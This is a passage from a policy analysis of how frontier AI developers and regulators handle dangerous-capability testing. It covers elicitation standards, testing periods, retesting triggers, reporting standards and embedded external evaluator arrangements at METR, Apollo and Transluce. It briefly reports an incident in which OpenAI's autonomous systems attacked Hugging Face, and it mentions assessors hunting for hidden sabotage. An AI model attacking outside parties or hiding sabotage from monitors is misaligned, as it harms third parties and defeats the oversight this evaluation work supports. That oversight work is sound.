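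OpenAI's written standard is nearly as demanding. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI aims to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could extract from the launch candidate. Testers should use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework gives no details of the capability tests. OpenAI published the framework one day before releasing o3, so it probably described existing practice more than it changed how OpenAI tested that model. The company has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

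Under Anthropic's policy in 2024 and 2025, testers similarly had to allow for the scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting available to a realistic attacker. In February 2026, Anthropic reorganized the policy around Risk Reports, which it planned to publish every three to six months. These combine evidence about capabilities, threats and safeguards into an overall judgment of risk, and outside experts review some of them. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, has been able to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, has separate provisions on the reviewers' timing and access. Reviewers can challenge weak evidence, as METR did with the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6. But reviewing a report does not replace running better tests, and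 reviewers may lack the access or time to do both.

Google DeepMind partly allows for missed ability by setting alert thresholds below the capability levels it considers critical. Reaching an alert threshold prompts a closer assessment before the model reaches the critical level. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed for an "adequate safety buffer" but did not specify its size. The buffer works only if it is larger than the elicitation gap. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels in some risk areas. A critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with little outside accountability.

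California's act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act sets no standard for elicitation, so a developer could satisfy these rules with a weak test, provided it described the test honestly.

### How long testers get

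The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. California's act and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no minimum. METR's 15 days with o3 would have fallen at least five business days short of the EU figure, even if OpenAI was counting only business days. Short testing periods continued into 2026, when SecureBio had about 15 business days between its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report that November.

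The code also requires developers to use independent external evaluators. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes exemptions for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator and for those that can show, partly by comparing benchmark scores, that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code.

If a developer under-elicits a new model, the model may appear no more capable than its predecessor and qualify for the second exemption. The developer would then avoid the outside testing that would have exposed the error. For example, OpenAI's published hacking scores for o1 and o1-preview would have favoured an exemption. Preventing this would require the developer to show that it had elicited both models equally well.

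OpenAI's framework has a weaker provision on outside testing. The company decides whether a release needs deeper third-party testing, and arranges it if suitable testers are available and the work is feasible. METR could not have used this provision to demand more time with o3.

### Which version they must test

Under the EU code, developers must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and update it if later changes materially undermine their case that the risk is acceptable. The code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before users get the changed model. Developers must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

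These rules cover almost exactly what happened with o1, including its late post-training and its pro mode. OpenAI could still have argued that none of the changes was material, because the code sets no numerical limit, but it would have had to make that argument to the European AI Office before release instead of publishing it two weeks later.

In the framework it applied to o1, OpenAI promised to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as well as additional hardware. The 2025 framework drops the doubling rule. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

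Google DeepMind has also replaced numerical triggers for testing with judgment. In 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A later version of its framework requires an assessment before a new model's first external release, and another for an updated model only if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to the summary in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*. A few weeks of post-training like o1's would not have triggered a new test under the old rule. It could under the new one, but only if someone had already measured the increase.

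Most retesting rules depend on whether an update has made a material difference, which a developer cannot know until it has run some tests on the updated model. With little effort, a developer could run the same short set of agent tasks on every launch candidate and use the results to decide whether fuller testing is needed.

California law requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase, so a developer could dispute whether a change like o1's late post-training required a new report.

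### What test reports should disclose

STREAM, the reporting standard that the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all fell short of, has several items that bear on these disputes. Under the standard, developers should identify the model version they tested and explain how it relates to the released version. They should describe the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and other elicitation methods, in enough detail for a reader to judge the test. They should also report what result would have changed their conclusion and how much time staff had to consider the results before release.

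STREAM's item on model versions would have required OpenAI to name the tested checkpoints in its original o1 system card. But STREAM is voluntary, and it was written for chemical and biological tests, not the hacking and software tests that o1's late changes probably affected most.

Staufer and colleagues proposed audit cards in 2025 to record the conditions under which evaluators work. An audit card identifies the evaluators and any conflicts of interest, the scope and methods of their work, and their access to models and resources. It also records how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the results. Most of the existing evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined left out important information of this kind.

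A card for METR's work on o3 would have recorded the simple scaffolds and short testing time that OpenAI's summary left out. Both reporting proposals make it harder to present a quick test as a thorough one, though neither improves the test itself.

Practice has improved in places. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI showed how scores changed with the amount of reasoning instead of giving a single figure. A similar curve for o1 would have given readers some idea of what pro mode might add. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.6 with recent snapshots of older models, whose scores may differ from those published at release. This allows a fairer comparison with the versions people now use, but readers cannot use the snapshots' scores to check the original findings.

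### Access between releases

Even a long test of the final checkpoint misses some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development. Since early 2026, evaluators have obtained several kinds of access that do not depend on a release.

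For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed companies instead of individual models and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace.

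OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November. The clearest published terms are in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's periodic assessment | Developers' strongest internal models, with raw reasoning, and non-public information about their use and monitoring | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | METR wrote the report; developers approved which non-public information it could include |
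| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six people | Began in October 2026; first report on 5 November | Anthropic has no veto but can redact non-public information; METR can disclose that it did so |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems, for six people | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
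| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, including at least one that is only used internally, and selected alignment tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

OpenAI also intends to let METR examine its largest reinforcement learning run, including checkpoints from different stages, for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire, the fourth organization, studies how models work internally and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

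These arrangements best address the complaint about testing time, because months of access let evaluators repair a scaffold and rerun tests before a launch candidate exists. They also help with the complaint about model versions if evaluators can run the same tests on successive checkpoints. With such access to o1, METR could have learned which tool formats OpenAI used in training, fixed more of the likely spurious failures, and measured how much the late post-training raised the scores. With o3, it could have finished adapting its scaffolds before the final 15 days.

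OpenAI's access agreements do less to address under-elicited capability tests, because they mainly concern alignment, monitoring and safeguards. Assessors could find every hidden attempt at sabotage without establishing whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. More access of this kind would probably not have changed the biology finding for o3, which depended mostly on how much proof OpenAI required.

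Access to a company's daily work can provide a different check on capability. METR's first assessment under the Anthropic arrangement examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Staff who use a model for months are likely to find better prompts and tools than a tester can in a week, so their results are useful evidence about AI self-improvement. They are much less useful for assessing biological or cyber attack capabilities, because staff do not attempt such attacks in normal work.

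OpenAI has also added internal checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. These reviews could catch a model that changed between tests, but OpenAI conducts them itself. The November post gives outsiders no new right to run tests or publish results.

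### Cost, confidentiality and delay

Outside evaluation costs little for a leading developer but a lot for a nonprofit. METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work, including periodic risk assessment, could use about $5 million in 2026. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace, which protects its independence but means it must fund its staff from other sources. Qualified people may be harder to find than money, since both Anthropic and OpenAI rely on METR. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, so the company already accepts considerable expense for safety.

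Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Anthropic said that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, and they use codenames. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but they do not settle what evaluators may publish.

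The new agreements improve on METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended significantly on that evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation, because they cannot examine most of the evidence themselves.

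Critics of OpenAI's pilot thought confidentiality had restricted access too much. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce said its access was not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees OpenAI had not approved in advance. These conversations could matter for elicitation, because employees may know of a prompt or tool that makes a model perform much better. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI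 formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Longer testing can also delay a release, and evaluators may have to delay their reports. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a test was too weak, since publishing that would not help an attacker much.

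A developer can avoid much of the delay to a release by giving testers early checkpoints and repeating the most informative tests on the launch candidate. Periodic assessments do not delay releases, but their results may arrive late. METR published its Frontier Risk Report about nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5.
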